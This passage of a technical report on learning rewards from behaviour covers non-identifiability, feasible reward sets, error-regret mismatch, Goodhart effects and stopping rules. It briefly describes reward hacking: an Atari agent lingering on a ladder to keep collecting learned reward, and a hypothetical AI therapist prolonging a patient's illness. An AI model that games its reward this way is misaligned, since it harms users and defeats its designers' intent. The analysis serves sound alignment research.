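Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour can never be enough to learn both a person's reward and a model of how they behave. Learning both would avoid the need to assume a behaviour model, and assumed models are wrong. The paper describes a person by a reward R and a planner p, a function that turns any reward into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's skill and biases. An observer sees only the resulting policy, p(R).

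For any policy and any reward, some planner turns that reward into that policy. One example is the planner that ignores its input and always returns that policy. Perfect knowledge of the expert's behaviour therefore doesn't, by itself, rule out any reward.

The possible loss is large. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem by Everitt and colleagues (2017) that for any policy, there is a reward under which its regret is at least half the worst regret possible for any policy and reward. If the worst regret is G, and an agent's policy has regret x under the reward where G occurs, then its regret under the negative of that reward is at least G − x. One of these two regrets must be at least G/2.

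When several explanations fit the same behaviour, the usual remedy is to prefer the simplest one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the planner and the reward. Any pair that fits the behaviour can be run to produce the observed policy, so it can't be much simpler than the policy. The first three pairs below need only the policy and a few extra lines of code, so they are about as simple as a fitting pair can be.

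| Planner | Reward | What an optimiser of this reward does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ignores the reward and returns the observed policy | 0 everywhere | anything |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for the person's action, 0 for others | copies the person |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for the person's action, 0 for others | avoids whatever the person does |
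| The true planner with its input negated | −R* | gets the worst possible true return |

The second reward, the copying reward from earlier in the report, gives containment if the person is optimal and otherwise reproduces their mistakes. The last pair is the most troubling because negating both the reward and the planner's input adds almost nothing to program length, so we can't use simplicity to distinguish a person's goals from their opposites. A driver who always goes Left may want to go Left and be competent, or may want to avoid Left and always do the opposite of what they want.

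Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible explanation of a person is much more complex than the first three pairs, so that a preference for simplicity would favour the wrong answer. They support this by pointing to how much detail a sensible planner has to include. For example, in one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and a full account would have to explain why the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. The measure of complexity also depends on the programming language. The argument about the negated reward is stronger because it requires only a language in which negation adds little complexity, and no claim about how complex people are.

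More data don't help. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a follow-up to the paper, compares the problem to choosing between two physical theories that make exactly the same predictions. Nobody needs to choose between such theories, but the choice of reward matters because a machine that maximises R* behaves very differently from one that maximises −R*.

### What can be said in reply

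Armstrong and Mindermann don't conclude that learning rewards is hopeless. People constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and these judgements often agree. The theorem applies to people too, so they must share assumptions that they didn't get from observing behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and propose looking for a minimal set to build into a learner.

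The robustness theorem for Boltzmann-rational experts suggests how small such a set could be. If a person takes every action sometimes, and takes the best actions in each state most often, their behaviour determines the optimal policies, whatever the rest of their planner does. This assumption excludes planners that ignore or negate their reward, but it isn't true of everyone. Someone who puts off an unpleasant task on most days would seem to prefer putting it off, even if doing it were better by their own reward.

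Another reply is to model particular biases. Evans and colleagues (2016) did this for hyperbolic discounting, in which people are disproportionately impatient about the near future. According to Hong and colleagues, Chan and colleagues (2021) showed that a learner that knows in what way a person is irrational can sometimes infer the reward better than it could from an optimal expert. This fits the earlier finding that noisy mistakes reveal how much worse one action is than another. Shah and colleagues (2019) tried to learn the biases themselves from demonstrations in several similar tasks, and concluded that this was difficult without prior knowledge.

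The stability result of Hong and colleagues is sometimes relevant here, but it shows only that refining a model of the expert can help when the model is already close to the truth. It gives no way to tell from behaviour whether a model is close, and a negated planner with a negated reward fits the behaviour exactly as well as the true planner and reward.

### When judges treat a means as an end

Learning from judgements has its own version of this problem. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, consider judges who prefer a piece of behaviour partly because of what it will lead to. The learner assumes that they are comparing only the rewards along the way. The example has three states:

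- **The common state** has a reward of 0. The agent can stay or try to move on, and each attempt succeeds with a small probability ε.
- **The instrumental goal** has a reward of −1. The agent can stay or move on to the terminal goal, which always works.
- **The terminal goal** has a large reward, M. The agent then returns to the common state whatever it does.

The aim is to maximise the undiscounted long-run average reward per step. The best policy is to move at every step, which gives an average of ε(M − 1)/(1 + 2ε). With M = 20 and ε = 1/15, this is 19/17 ≈ 1.12. The worst policy is to reach the instrumental goal and stay there, which gives an average of −1.

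Now suppose a judge compares two steps from the same state, such as staying in the common state and moving to the instrumental goal. The judge scores each step by adding the reward of the starting state to the long-run value V of the state where the step ends. The starting reward is the same for both, so the judge's preference depends only on the difference in V. A learner who attributes these preferences to reward infers R̂ = V, up to a constant. If the common state's learned reward is set to 0, the numbers above give learned rewards of 16.8 for the instrumental goal and 18.9 for the terminal goal.

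| Policy | Share of time in common, instrumental and terminal states | True average reward | Learned average reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always move | 15/17, 1/17, 1/17 | 1.12 | 2.10 |
| Stay in the common state | 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Move to the instrumental goal and stay | 0, 1, 0 | −1 | 16.8 |

The only optimal behaviour in the long run under R̂ is the worst possible behaviour under R*. Containment fails completely, even though the learner's model fits the judge's preferences perfectly and more comparisons of this kind would not reveal any error. With ε = 1/15, the same happens for any M above about 1.08.

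The instrumental goal is valuable because it leads to the terminal goal, but R̂ rewards the agent for every step it spends at the instrumental goal. If R̂ instead rewarded the increase in value from one state to the next, staying put would earn no bonus and the optimal policies would be unchanged, as with potential shaping. For the same reason, mistaking regret-based preferences for partial returns does less damage, as the previous section described.

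Longer fragments contain more actual reward, so the learner recovers a mixture of reward and value. Suppose this mixture is R̂ = (1 − w)R* + wV. I calculate from the paper's conditions that, with M = 20 and ε = 1/15, a weight w of about 0.13 is enough to make the agent stay at the instrumental goal. Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed weight, however small, has the same effect if M is large enough and ε small enough. For w = 0.01, M above 90,000 and ε below 1/300 are sufficient.

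The numbers are extreme and the example is deliberately simple, but Marklund and colleagues expect similar failures wherever the agent can't visit highly rewarding states often but can easily linger in states that are valuable only for what they lead to. They point to a 2018 study by Ibarz and colleagues in which an agent used a learned reward to learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The agent had to climb a ladder to get a key it needed to complete the level, but it stayed on the top rung indefinitely. Completing the level would have ended the game and cut off the learned reward. They also imagine an AI therapist for obsessive compulsive disorder that keeps encouraging a patient to resist a compulsion for a minute at a time, because a cured patient would stop coming.

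### Learning from several imperfect demonstrators

An alternative to modelling an expert's mistakes is to put a limit on how much they cost. Kim and colleagues assume that no demonstrator is necessarily optimal, but that each comes with a bound ε_k on how far their normalised return falls short of the best. A reward r is feasible if, for every demonstrator k with occupancy d_k,

max_d r·d − r·d_k ≤ ε_k.

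The left side is demonstrator k's shortfall under r. The rewards are non-negative and sum to 1, which fixes the scale of the bounds. The earlier linear test for consistency still works if its equation becomes an inequality with slack ε_k, and the same function v applies to all the demonstrators.

Suppose the true rewards for Left, Middle and Right are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Ann goes Left on half of her trips and Right on the other half, so she averages 0.35 and her bound is 0.15. Her choices still rule out some rewards. Under (0.4, 0.6, 0), for example, she would average 0.2 and fall 0.4 short. The rewards (0.2, 0.4, 0.4) remain feasible because she would fall only 0.1 short, even though they wrongly make Left the worst route. Under the feasible rewards, Left can be up to 0.3 worse than the best route. Adding Bob, who splits his trips evenly between Left and Middle and has a bound of 0.1, lowers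 this maximum to 0.2.

Adding a demonstrator never enlarges the feasible set. It shrinks the set exactly when the new bound, ε_k, is below the demonstrator's largest shortfall under any previously feasible reward. For example, a demonstrator who visits new state-action pairs shrinks the set if ε_k is less than the fraction of time spent on those pairs, divided by the number of pairs that earlier demonstrators visited.

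The target is the feasible set of an unobserved, truly optimal expert with occupancy d*. Kim and colleagues measure the remaining mismatch by the "gap", the largest shortfall of d* under any feasible reward. Both of their recovery theorems assume that the declared bounds don't exclude any of the rewards the learner is trying to recover.

**Recovery from nearly optimal demonstrators.** Take any weighted average of the demonstrators' occupancies, d, and the same average of their bounds, ε. The gap is then at most

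‖d − d\*‖₁ + ε,

where the first term is the sum of the absolute differences between the two occupancies. A driver who goes Left 95% of the time and Right 5% is at a distance of 0.1 from always going Left. With a bound of 0.05, the gap is at most 0.15. Averaging helps less than it might seem to. If the optimal policy is deterministic, d* is a corner of the occupancy polytope, and an average can get close to a corner only if at least one of the demonstrators is close to it.

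**Recovery from coverage.** The second theorem needs no demonstrator who is nearly optimal. It guarantees a gap of at most δ if, for every reward r̃ under which d* falls more than δ short, there is a demonstrator k and a reward r' such that

- d* is optimal under r', and demonstrator k's shortfall under r' is within δ of the bound ε_k without exceeding it;
- the lead of d* over demonstrator k is larger under r̃ than under r'.

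Demonstrator k then rules out r̃, because k's shortfall under r̃ is the sum of three parts:

(shortfall of d\* under r̃) + (increase in the lead of d\* over k) + (shortfall of k under r').

The first part is more than δ, the second is positive and the third is at least ε_k − δ, so the total exceeds ε_k. When Ann rules out (0.4, 0.6, 0), with the true reward as r', the three parts are 0.2, 0.05 and 0.15, which add up to her shortfall of 0.4.

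Finitely many demonstrators can satisfy this condition, but it is hard to meet because the bounds have to be nearly tight and every bad reward needs a demonstrator who exposes it. A learner can't check whether the condition holds without knowing d*. Kim and colleagues suggest that users who don't know the bounds treat them as tuning parameters, starting with loose ones and tightening them while monitoring performance.

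### Why a gap of zero is not containment

The gap measures how far the optimal expert falls short under the learned reward. If it is zero, every feasible reward is consistent with the optimal expert, but a policy that is optimal under one of these rewards may still be terrible. For example, a constant reward is feasible whatever the demonstrators do, and the optimal expert has no shortfall under it, because every policy does equally well.

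Containment also depends on which reward the learner chooses from the feasible set. If the gap is zero and the set contains R*, any reward in the set's relative interior gives containment, by the earlier interior-point result. Kim and colleagues suggest a weaker safeguard, a margin on actions that no demonstrator takes. If the margin is m, a policy that spends a fraction x of its time on such actions falls short by at least mx minus the smallest ε_k. The margin discourages untried behaviour but doesn't address the mistakes that demonstrators do make, such as Ann's trips to the right.

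### How the method performs

Kim and colleagues compare their method with two that fit a single reward to all the data. The first, maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning with a fixed noise level for each demonstrator, can go wrong when bad demonstrators outnumber good ones. Suppose one driver with β = 5 nearly always goes Left, the better of two routes, and 22 drivers with β = 0.5 always go Right. By my calculation from their proof, the fitted reward is then at least 0.5 higher for Right than for Left. In Kim and colleagues' method, a bad driver with a bound of 1 has no influence. The second comparison method learns from rankings of demonstrations, and can fail when good and mediocre demonstrations are both ranked above a bad one but not against each other.

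Their first experiment uses a 20 × 20 grid with 20 portals. At a portal's entrance, a demonstrator takes the best action if they know the portal, and otherwise follows the best route that ignores it. The researchers recorded 100 trajectories of 40 steps from each demonstrator, set every bound to 0.1 and averaged the results over 20 random maps. The table gives the shortfall of the optimal policy under the learned reward.

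| Demonstrators | Method | With 1 demonstrator | With 20 demonstrators |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The k-th knows k portals | Feasible set | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| Each knows one different portal | Feasible set | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

The second case is more impressive because no demonstrator becomes good, whereas the twentieth demonstrator in the first case knows every portal and is optimal. But a constant reward would have scored a perfect 0 in both cases. The method avoids constant rewards by choosing the feasible reward that most favours the demonstrators over a poor baseline policy, but these scores don't show whether bad policies are also optimal under the chosen reward.

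The second experiment comes closer to testing that. Kim and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to score answers to arithmetic problems that require one to five calls to tools such as "add" and "multiply". Each of five demonstrators could use only one tool and made dummy calls for the others. They measured how often the trained model scored the correct answer above one with at most one wrong call. A constant reward would get 50% on this test. Over 10 runs, the feasible-set method averaged 63.7% with one demonstrator and 75.2% with all five, while maximum entropy averaged 32.3%. The feasible-set method was clearly better, but even with five demonstrators it scored the flawed answer higher in about a quarter of cases, and optimising a policy against the learned reward would exploit those errors.

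Imperfect demonstrators can also be useful when an optimal one is available. *Sub-optimal Experts Mitigate Ambiguity in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Poiani et al., 2024), cited by Kim and colleagues, shows that extra demonstrations from suboptimal experts shrink the feasible set of an optimal one. Suppose the optimal expert always goes Left, and a second driver, known to be at most 0.1 worse than optimal, always goes Middle. Any reward that puts Middle more than 0.1 behind Left is then infeasible. If the bound is 0, Middle must also be optimal, and the learner discovers a tie that the first driver's demonstrations didn't reveal. The second driver's demonstrations don't rule out a constant reward, however, so the learner still has to avoid the boundary of the feasible set.

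## How estimation error and imperfect optimisation affect the guarantee

Learners have limited data and optimisers usually stop short of the best policy, so both R̂ and the policy trained on it will be slightly wrong. Containment can still hold despite these errors. In a finite environment, when R̂ is an estimate of R* itself, a short argument shows how much error is allowed.

### How close to the true reward is close enough

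Let g be the smallest true loss, in normalised return, among the deterministic policies that are not optimal under R*. (If every policy is optimal, containment holds trivially.) A finite environment has finitely many deterministic policies, so g is positive. Suppose R̂ differs from R* by at most η in every entry. The entries of an occupancy add up to 1, so switching from R* to R̂ changes each policy's normalised return by at most η. For an optimal occupancy d* and the occupancy d of a deterministic policy that is not optimal, this gives

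R̂·(d* − d) ≥ R*·(d* − d) − 2η ≥ g − 2η.

If η < g/2, the right side is positive, so no such policy can be optimal under R̂. The optimal occupancies under R̂ form a face of the polytope, and the corners of that face belong to deterministic policies, which must all be truly optimal. Every other point on the face is a weighted average of those corners and is therefore truly optimal too. So containment holds. (For the strict sense of "optimal", take the smallest g over all possible starting states.)

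In the three-route example, the true rewards for Left, Middle and Right are (1, 1, 0), and an occupancy is the share of trips on each route. The reward for Right is 1 lower than for the other two, so g = 1 and any error below 0.5 is harmless.

| Learned reward | Largest error | Optimal routes | Containment? | Equality? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1.01, 1, 0) | 0.01 | Left | yes | no |
| (0.6, 0.9, 0.45) | 0.45 | Middle | yes | no |
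| (0.7, 0.7, 0.4) | 0.4 | Left, Middle | yes | yes |
| (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | Left, Middle, Right | no | no |

Equality is much more fragile, because it holds here only if the errors for Left and Middle are exactly the same, which random errors almost never are. A user who needs the ties can recover them by treating near-ties as ties. Under R̂, the truly optimal policies fall at most 2η short of the best policy's value, and the other deterministic policies fall at least g − 2η short. If η is below g/4, a cut-off of 2η separates the two groups.

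In long tasks, g can be very small. Suppose two endless paths, A and B, give the same reward at every step, except that A gives 1 less at the first step. With γ = 0.99, this lowers A's normalised return by only 0.01. If R̂ overestimates every reward on A by 0.006 and underestimates every reward on B by 0.006, A has the higher return under R̂, even though no entry is off by more than 0.006.

### Why demonstrations need a different target

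The argument applies directly to noisy comparisons of fragments with a known noise level, because these determine R* completely. Demonstrations don't determine R* completely, so more of them bring the learner closer to some consistent reward, but not necessarily to R*. That reward may be far from R* and have bad optimal policies, as (1, 0, 1) does when the expert always goes Left.

The argument still works if the target is R′, the reward the learner would choose with unlimited data. Let g′ be the smallest loss under R′ among deterministic policies that are not optimal under R′. If R̂ is within g′/2 of R′, then OPT(R̂) ⊆ OPT(R′). If R′ is also in the relative interior of the feasible set, then OPT(R′) ⊆ OPT(R*), so OPT(R̂) ⊆ OPT(R*). The larger g′ is, the less accurate the estimate needs to be. More data can't help if the learner's rule for choosing a reward leads to an R′ with optimal policies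 that are not optimal under R*.

### Estimating the feasible set

Much of the theory estimates the whole feasible set of rewards instead of choosing one. Metelli and colleagues study tasks of H steps with rewards between −1 and 1. Their learner can query a simulator in any state, with any action, at any step. The learner estimates the transition probabilities from the results and computes the feasible set as if these estimates were exact.

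The error is the Hausdorff distance between the true and estimated sets. This is the largest distance from any reward in either set to the closest reward in the other, where the distance between two rewards is their largest difference in any entry. For example, if the expert always goes Left but the learner estimates that the expert always goes Middle, the Hausdorff distance is 1. The true set contains the reward (1, −1, −1), and the closest rewards in the learner's set, such as (0, 0, −1), are at distance 1 from it.

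The main stability theorem bounds the distance between the sets by 2ρ/(1 + ρ), where ρ is the largest value, over all states, actions and steps, of the learner's error multiplied by the number of steps left. The error is the sum of the absolute errors in the transition probabilities, plus 1 if the learner is wrong about whether the expert ever takes the action. In a 20-step task, if the learner knows which actions the expert takes and the transition errors add up to at most 0.001 for every state, action and step, then ρ is at most 0.02 and the sets are at most 0.04 apart.

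This stability depends on letting the reward vary freely with the action and the step. Suppose the expert's action leads to state X with probability 50.1% and otherwise to state Y, while another action leads to each with equal probability. If the reward depends only on the state, the expert's choice implies that X is worth at least as much as Y. A learner who estimates the probability at 49.9% concludes the opposite. The true and estimated sets of rewards are then at least 1 apart, however small the estimation error. If the reward can also depend on the action, the learner can explain the same choice by a small bonus for the action itself, so a small error no longer causes a large change in the set. Metelli and colleagues show that stability also fails for rewards that can't change from step to step, and for rewards that must meet a fixed minimum margin. If the true environment only just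 allows the margin, a slight error can leave no reward that meets it. Looking for the largest available margin is safer than requiring one chosen in advance.

### How many samples the set requires

With S states and A actions, Metelli and colleagues prove that any algorithm that estimates the set to within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, needs in the worst case a number of samples of order

(H³SA/ε²) · (log(1/δ) + S).

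If the transition probabilities are the same at every step, H³ becomes H². Sampling every state, action and step equally often achieves this rate up to logarithmic factors, so no other strategy can do much better in the worst case. Halving ε quadruples the number of samples needed, and in large problems, ten times as many states require about a hundred times as many samples.

The constants are much less certain than the rate. For a learner that already knows the expert's policy, with 20 states, 4 actions, 12 steps, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the lower-bound formula gives about 85,000 samples and the upper-bound formula gives about 28 billion. The bounds are therefore more useful for judging how the number of samples needed scales with the problem than for planning how much data to collect.

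*Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* uses a criterion based on policies. Each reward in the true set must have a counterpart in the estimated set whose optimal policies are nearly optimal under the true reward, and each estimated reward must be close in a similar sense to some reward in the true set. The paper's algorithm explores by acting in the environment, without a simulator that can jump to any state, and needs on the order of H⁵SA/ε² samples.

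All these numbers grow with the number of states. In *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?*, Lazzati and colleagues prove that this is unavoidable if the learner doesn't know the expert's policy, even when rewards and transitions are linear in known features. In their example, the reward in every state is w for action 1 and zero for action 2. Any w ≥ 0 is consistent with an expert who takes action 1 everywhere, but only w = 0 is consistent with one who takes action 2 in a single state and action 1 in the rest. The learner has to find that state to tell the two cases apart, so it needs a number of expert samples proportional to the number of states.

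They instead estimate a reward's (non)compatibility, which is how far the expert's return falls short of the best return under that reward. In linear problems with d features, this takes about (H⁵d/ε²)(d + log(1/δ)) episodes of exploration and H³d log(1/δ)/ε² expert trajectories, regardless of the number of states. The "+ S" in the earlier formula also drops out when the environment is finite and the learner has only a few candidate rewards.

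### Inner and outer estimates from recorded data

Often the learner can't query a simulator or the expert and has only recordings. In *Offline Inverse RL*, Lazzati and colleagues assume that it has trajectories from the expert and from a second policy that explores more widely. If some actions appear in neither dataset, their consequences stay unknown however long the recordings are, and the learner can't determine the feasible set. It can bracket it instead:

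- The inner set contains the rewards that make the expert optimal under every transition model that fits the recordings.
- The outer set contains the rewards that make the expert optimal under at least one such model.

Suppose an expert always goes Left and no recording shows whether Right leads to a beach or a rubbish dump. A reward of 1 for Left, 2 for the beach and 0 for the dump is in the outer set, because going Left is optimal if Right leads to the dump. It isn't in the inner set, because Right might lead to the beach.

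With limited recordings, even the transition probabilities of recorded actions are uncertain. The paper's algorithm, PIRLO, therefore considers all transition models in a confidence region around its estimated model. With probability at least 1 − δ, every reward in its inner estimate is feasible, and every feasible reward is in its outer estimate. This holds for any amount of data, since less data only widens the gap between the two estimates. The approach adds a term to the number of trajectories needed to make both estimates accurate. This term grows with H⁶ and is larger if the exploring policy rarely visits some of the expert's state-action pairs.

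Lazzati and colleagues suggest using PIRLO as a sanity check on rewards from other algorithms, and they tried this with highway driving data. A reward may pass, fail or remain undecided. A pass shows only that the reward is consistent with the expert's behaviour, which is always true of a constant reward. A stricter test would give containment. PIRLO compares the lowest plausible value of the expert's action with the highest plausible value of each alternative. If the expert's value is strictly higher in this comparison in every state the expert visits, every policy optimal under that reward follows the expert. If the expert is optimal, containment then holds with the same probability.

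Recordings of the expert alone are not enough to learn an informative reward. Lazzati and colleagues prove that, with only this data, every reward in the inner set must give the expert's action at least as high an immediate reward as any alternative in every state the expert visits. Such a reward can't represent an expert who gives something up now to gain more later, and using it comes close to merely copying the expert.

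### What close sets imply for one chosen reward

If the estimated feasible set is within ε of the true one, it contains a reward within ε of R*. Metelli and colleagues show that optimising this reward loses at most an amount of order Hε in true return. But the learner has no way to identify this reward. The one it picks is within ε of some consistent reward, whose optimal policies may do very badly under R*, even if ε = 0. They list as an open question how their guarantee for the set relates to a guarantee for a single selected reward.

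For a deterministic expert, a margin between the best policy's return and the others' gives a partial answer. Over H steps, an error of at most ε in each reward entry changes any policy's return by at most Hε. The expert is optimal under a consistent reward within ε of the chosen one, so its return under the chosen reward is at most 2Hε below the best. If one deterministic policy's return exceeds all the others' by more than 2Hε under the chosen reward, that policy must be the expert's, and containment holds. The learner has to measure this margin in the true environment, or allow for errors in its transition model as PIRLO does.

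Without a margin, near-consistency with the demonstrations guarantees almost nothing about the learned reward. Lazzati and colleagues imagine an expert who values a muffin at 1, a cake at 0.99 and a bad vegetable soup at −1, and so always eats the muffin. A learned reward could instead assign 0.99 to the muffin, −1 to the cake and 1 to the soup. Under this reward the muffin is only 0.01 worse than the best option, so the reward is almost perfectly compatible with the demonstrations. But optimising it means eating the soup, which is the worst option under the true reward and 2 below the muffin. Lazzati and colleagues stress that the demonstrations contain no information about the cake or the soup, so a better measure of fit to the expert's behaviour can't solve this.

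Exact consistency alone doesn't usefully bound the regret of a policy that is only approximately optimal for the learned reward either, because the earlier bound, ε/λ, is large when λ is tiny.

### Low test error and high regret

Developers who learn a reward from ratings or comparisons usually judge it by its average error on held-out data. This average can be low even if the error is large in a rare case, and optimising the learned reward may lead the policy to exactly that case. Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, call this an error-regret mismatch, in which the learned reward has low error on its data distribution but its optimal policy has high regret.

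In a summary of the paper, Lukas Fluri gives the formal definition. Let D(s,a) be the share of the data that falls on each state-action pair. The average error of R̂ is

Σ D(s,a) |R̂(s,a) − R*(s,a)| / (max R* − min R*),

and regret is a fraction of the gap between the best and worst true returns. The distribution D is safe for a tolerance ε and a regret limit L if every policy that is optimal under any reward with average error at most ε has regret below L.

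The positive theorem is that if D covers every state-action pair, then for any L above zero there is an ε small enough to make D safe. The learned reward for a pair with a share D(s,a) of the data can be wrong by at most ε(max R* − min R*)/D(s,a). A small enough ε therefore brings every learned reward within g/2 of its true value, and the g/2 argument applies. If L is the smallest positive regret of any deterministic policy, safety implies containment but not equality, because tiny errors can still break ties.

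The paper also gives an explicit condition that is enough for safety:

ε < (1 − γ)/√2 · (max J − min J)/(max R* − min R*) · min D(s,a) · L.

This bound is within a factor of √2 of the best possible. The problem is the term min D(s,a), the rarest state-action pair's share of the data. With a million pairs, that share is at most one millionth, so the condition requires an average error below one part in a million.

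Under the negative theorem, for an ε fixed in advance, D is unsafe if some policy has regret of at least L and the state-action pairs it visits together make up less than a fraction ε of the data. Suppose the true rewards for Left, Middle and Right are (1, 1, 0), and the training data are 60% Left, 39.5% Middle and 0.5% Right. A learned reward of (1, 1, 1.1) matches the true reward on 99.5% of the data and has an average error of 0.0055. The only optimal policy under this learned reward always goes Right, which has the highest possible regret. A developer who accepts any reward with an average error below 0.01 would accept this one.

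Collecting more data on the bad policy helps here, but not if there are too many bad policies. Fluri and colleagues prove that no data distribution is safe if at least 1/ε high-regret policies visit separate state-action pairs. With ε = 0.01, a hundred such policies are enough, because at least one of them must get no more than 1% of the data. They argue that this can easily happen with chatbots, because a chatbot can give the same harmful answer in many styles, such as with every space replaced by a cat emoji, and the training data can't cover them all well.

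These worst-case results show that a harmful reward can pass the test, but they don't show that training is likely to produce one, and Fluri notes that deep learning often does better than its worst case. He treats the results as weak evidence that current methods aren't mature enough for high-stakes uses, and as one possible explanation for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. Even outside the worst case, a low average error is little evidence that the learned reward is accurate on responses that the test data rarely include.

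### Why a penalty for leaving the reference model is not enough

Fluri and colleagues show that similar problems persist in language-model training, even with a KL penalty that discourages rare responses. Their positive theorem for penalised training also gives a weaker guarantee. With full coverage and a small enough error, the trained policy has lower regret than the reference policy, provided that the reference isn't already optimal for the penalised true objective. The trained policy may still be far from optimal.

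Their negative result for reinforcement learning from human feedback assumes that developers sample the responses for comparison from the reference model. The data are unsafe if every prompt has a bad response with a low enough probability under the reference model. Such responses are likely to exist, because a language model spreads a very small share of its probability over an enormous number of possible responses.

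An example with one prompt shows the mechanism. Suppose a good response has a true reward of 1 and a bad response has a true reward of 0. The reference model gives the bad response one time in a million, and the weight α on the KL penalty is 0.1. The trained policy is proportional to π_ref exp(R̂/α), so it gives the bad response 99% of the time if the learned reward for that response exceeds the good one's by

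0.1 × ln(99 × 1,000,000) ≈ 1.84.

A learned reward of 2.84 for the bad response is enough to overcome the penalty. This error is large, but the average error is negligible because the bad response appears in only about two comparisons per million. As the bad response gets rarer, the reward needed to overcome the penalty grows only with the logarithm of 1/π_ref, while the response's share of the data falls in proportion to π_ref. The average error needed to overcome the penalty therefore shrinks as the response gets rarer. A larger α helps in this example, but it also limits how much the model can improve.

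### Why further optimisation can lower the true return

An optimiser can reach a good policy and then move on to a bad one. Under Goodhart's law, a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise for it, and Karwowski and colleagues explain this effect with the geometry of the occupancy polytope. They project two rewards onto the directions in which occupancies can vary, and use the angle between the projections as the distance between the rewards. The angle is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies the same way.

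Suppose an optimiser always moves the occupancy in the direction that raises the learned return fastest. Inside the polytope, this is the direction of the projected R̂. If the angle between R̂ and R* is below 90°, the true return must rise too. When the optimiser reaches a boundary, it has to turn and move along that boundary. The new direction still raises the learned return, but it may lower the true one.

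Suppose the true rewards for the three routes are (1, 0.5, 0) and the learned ones are (0.9, 1, 0). Training starts from a driver who chooses a route at random.

| Stage | Share of Left, Middle, Right | Learned return | True return |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Reaches the boundary | 0.47, 0.53, 0 | 0.95 | 0.74 |
| Optimum of the learned reward | 0, 1, 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

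At first the driver shifts trips away from Right, which is the worst route under both rewards. Once no trips go Right, the driver can raise the learned return only by moving trips from Left to Middle, and the true return falls back to its initial value.

Each time the optimiser hits another boundary, the angle between its direction and R̂ grows or stays the same, so the learned return rises more slowly or at the same rate per unit of distance. This is why declines in the true return become more likely late in training. Karwowski and colleagues cite an experiment by Gao and colleagues (2023) in which a language model's true score also rose and then fell during training. The effect was weaker with larger reward models and more data.

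### When to stop

This geometry leads to a stopping rule for a user who knows that the angle between R̂ and R* is at most θ. Let d be the current occupancy and d′ the next one. The rule is to stop at d as soon as

R̂·(d′ − d) / ‖d′ − d‖ < sin θ · ‖MR̂‖,

where MR̂ is the projected reward. (The paper's pseudocode has this inequality the wrong way round.) The left side is the gain in learned return per unit of distance. If the step makes an angle φ with MR̂, this gain equals cos φ · ‖MR̂‖. The angle between the step and the true reward is at most φ + θ, so the true return can fall only if φ + θ exceeds 90°, which is the same as cos φ < sin θ.

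In the example, the angle between the two rewards is about 35° and ‖MR̂‖ is 0.78, so the threshold is 0.45. The gain per unit of distance is 0.78 before the boundary and 0.07 after it. The rule therefore stops the driver at the boundary, where the true return is highest along the path.

The early-stopping rule is cautious and can stop training too soon. If the true rewards were (0.5, 1, 0) instead, their angle with R̂ would be about 25°, so the same bound would cover them. Containment would hold and further training would raise the true return from 0.76 to 1, but the rule would still stop at the boundary. Early stopping therefore protects users who aren't sure that containment holds, but those who are sure, and whose optimiser reaches the optimum, do better to finish training.

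Karwowski and colleagues measured the problem and the remedy in small simulated environments, including grids, random decision problems and trees. They drew pairs of random rewards, treated one as true, and blended the two to make learned rewards at various distances from the true one. The true return rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 data points. This frequency depends on the rewards they sampled, so it doesn't predict how often rewards learned from people would fail.

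The stopping rule prevented the decline in every case, but it lost on average between 10% and 44% of the true reward, depending on the environment. The median loss was about 0.1% in the random decision problems and above 40% in a grid with a cliff along one side. Losses were smaller when θ was small.

The guarantee against a decline doesn't require a particular optimiser, though one whose gains don't shrink steadily may stop at a worse point than necessary. The bound θ matters much more, and a user can't calculate it from R̂ alone. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating it from the amount of training data, or from a costly direct evaluation of the true reward, such as expert judgement. If the estimate is too low, the rule may stop too late, and the policy can end up as bad as one trained with no stopping rule.

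## Testing a learned reward before adopting it

A learned reward is easiest to test when the tester already knows the true one. Researchers know it when they hide a reward from a learning algorithm to see whether the algorithm recovers it. Someone who has written down their own reward also knows it, and can test whether a robot that somebody else trained has the same reward. Most people who learn a reward do so because they can't write it down, so they have to rely on weaker checks.

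### The half-space test

Brown and colleagues assume that both rewards are weighted sums of the same known features. The learned reward of a state is then R̂(s) = ŵ·φ(s), where φ(s) lists the state's features and ŵ lists their weights. Let Φ(s,a) be the expected discounted feature totals from taking action a in state s and then following a policy that is optimal under R*. Under the learned weights, this course of action is worth ŵ·Φ(s,a). Their Lemma 1 states that containment holds if

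ŵ·[Φ(s,a) − Φ(s,b)] > 0

for every state s, every action a that is optimal there under R*, and every action b that isn't. Each inequality admits the weight vectors on one side of a plane through the origin, which is called a half-space. The learned weights pass if they lie in all of the half-spaces.

For the cleaning robot, we can treat each of the four state-action pairs as a feature. The weights are then the rewards w, l, c and b for waiting, leaving, cleaning and going back to the dock. With γ = 0.5, leaving the dock and cleaning forever is worth l + c, and waiting once before doing so is worth w + (l + c)/2. In the room, cleaning forever is worth 2c, and going back once is worth b + (l + c)/2. The two inequalities simplify to

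l + c > 2w and 3c > l + 2b.

The copying reward, which is 1 for leaving and cleaning and 0 for everything else, passes both. The zero reward fails because the inequalities are strict.

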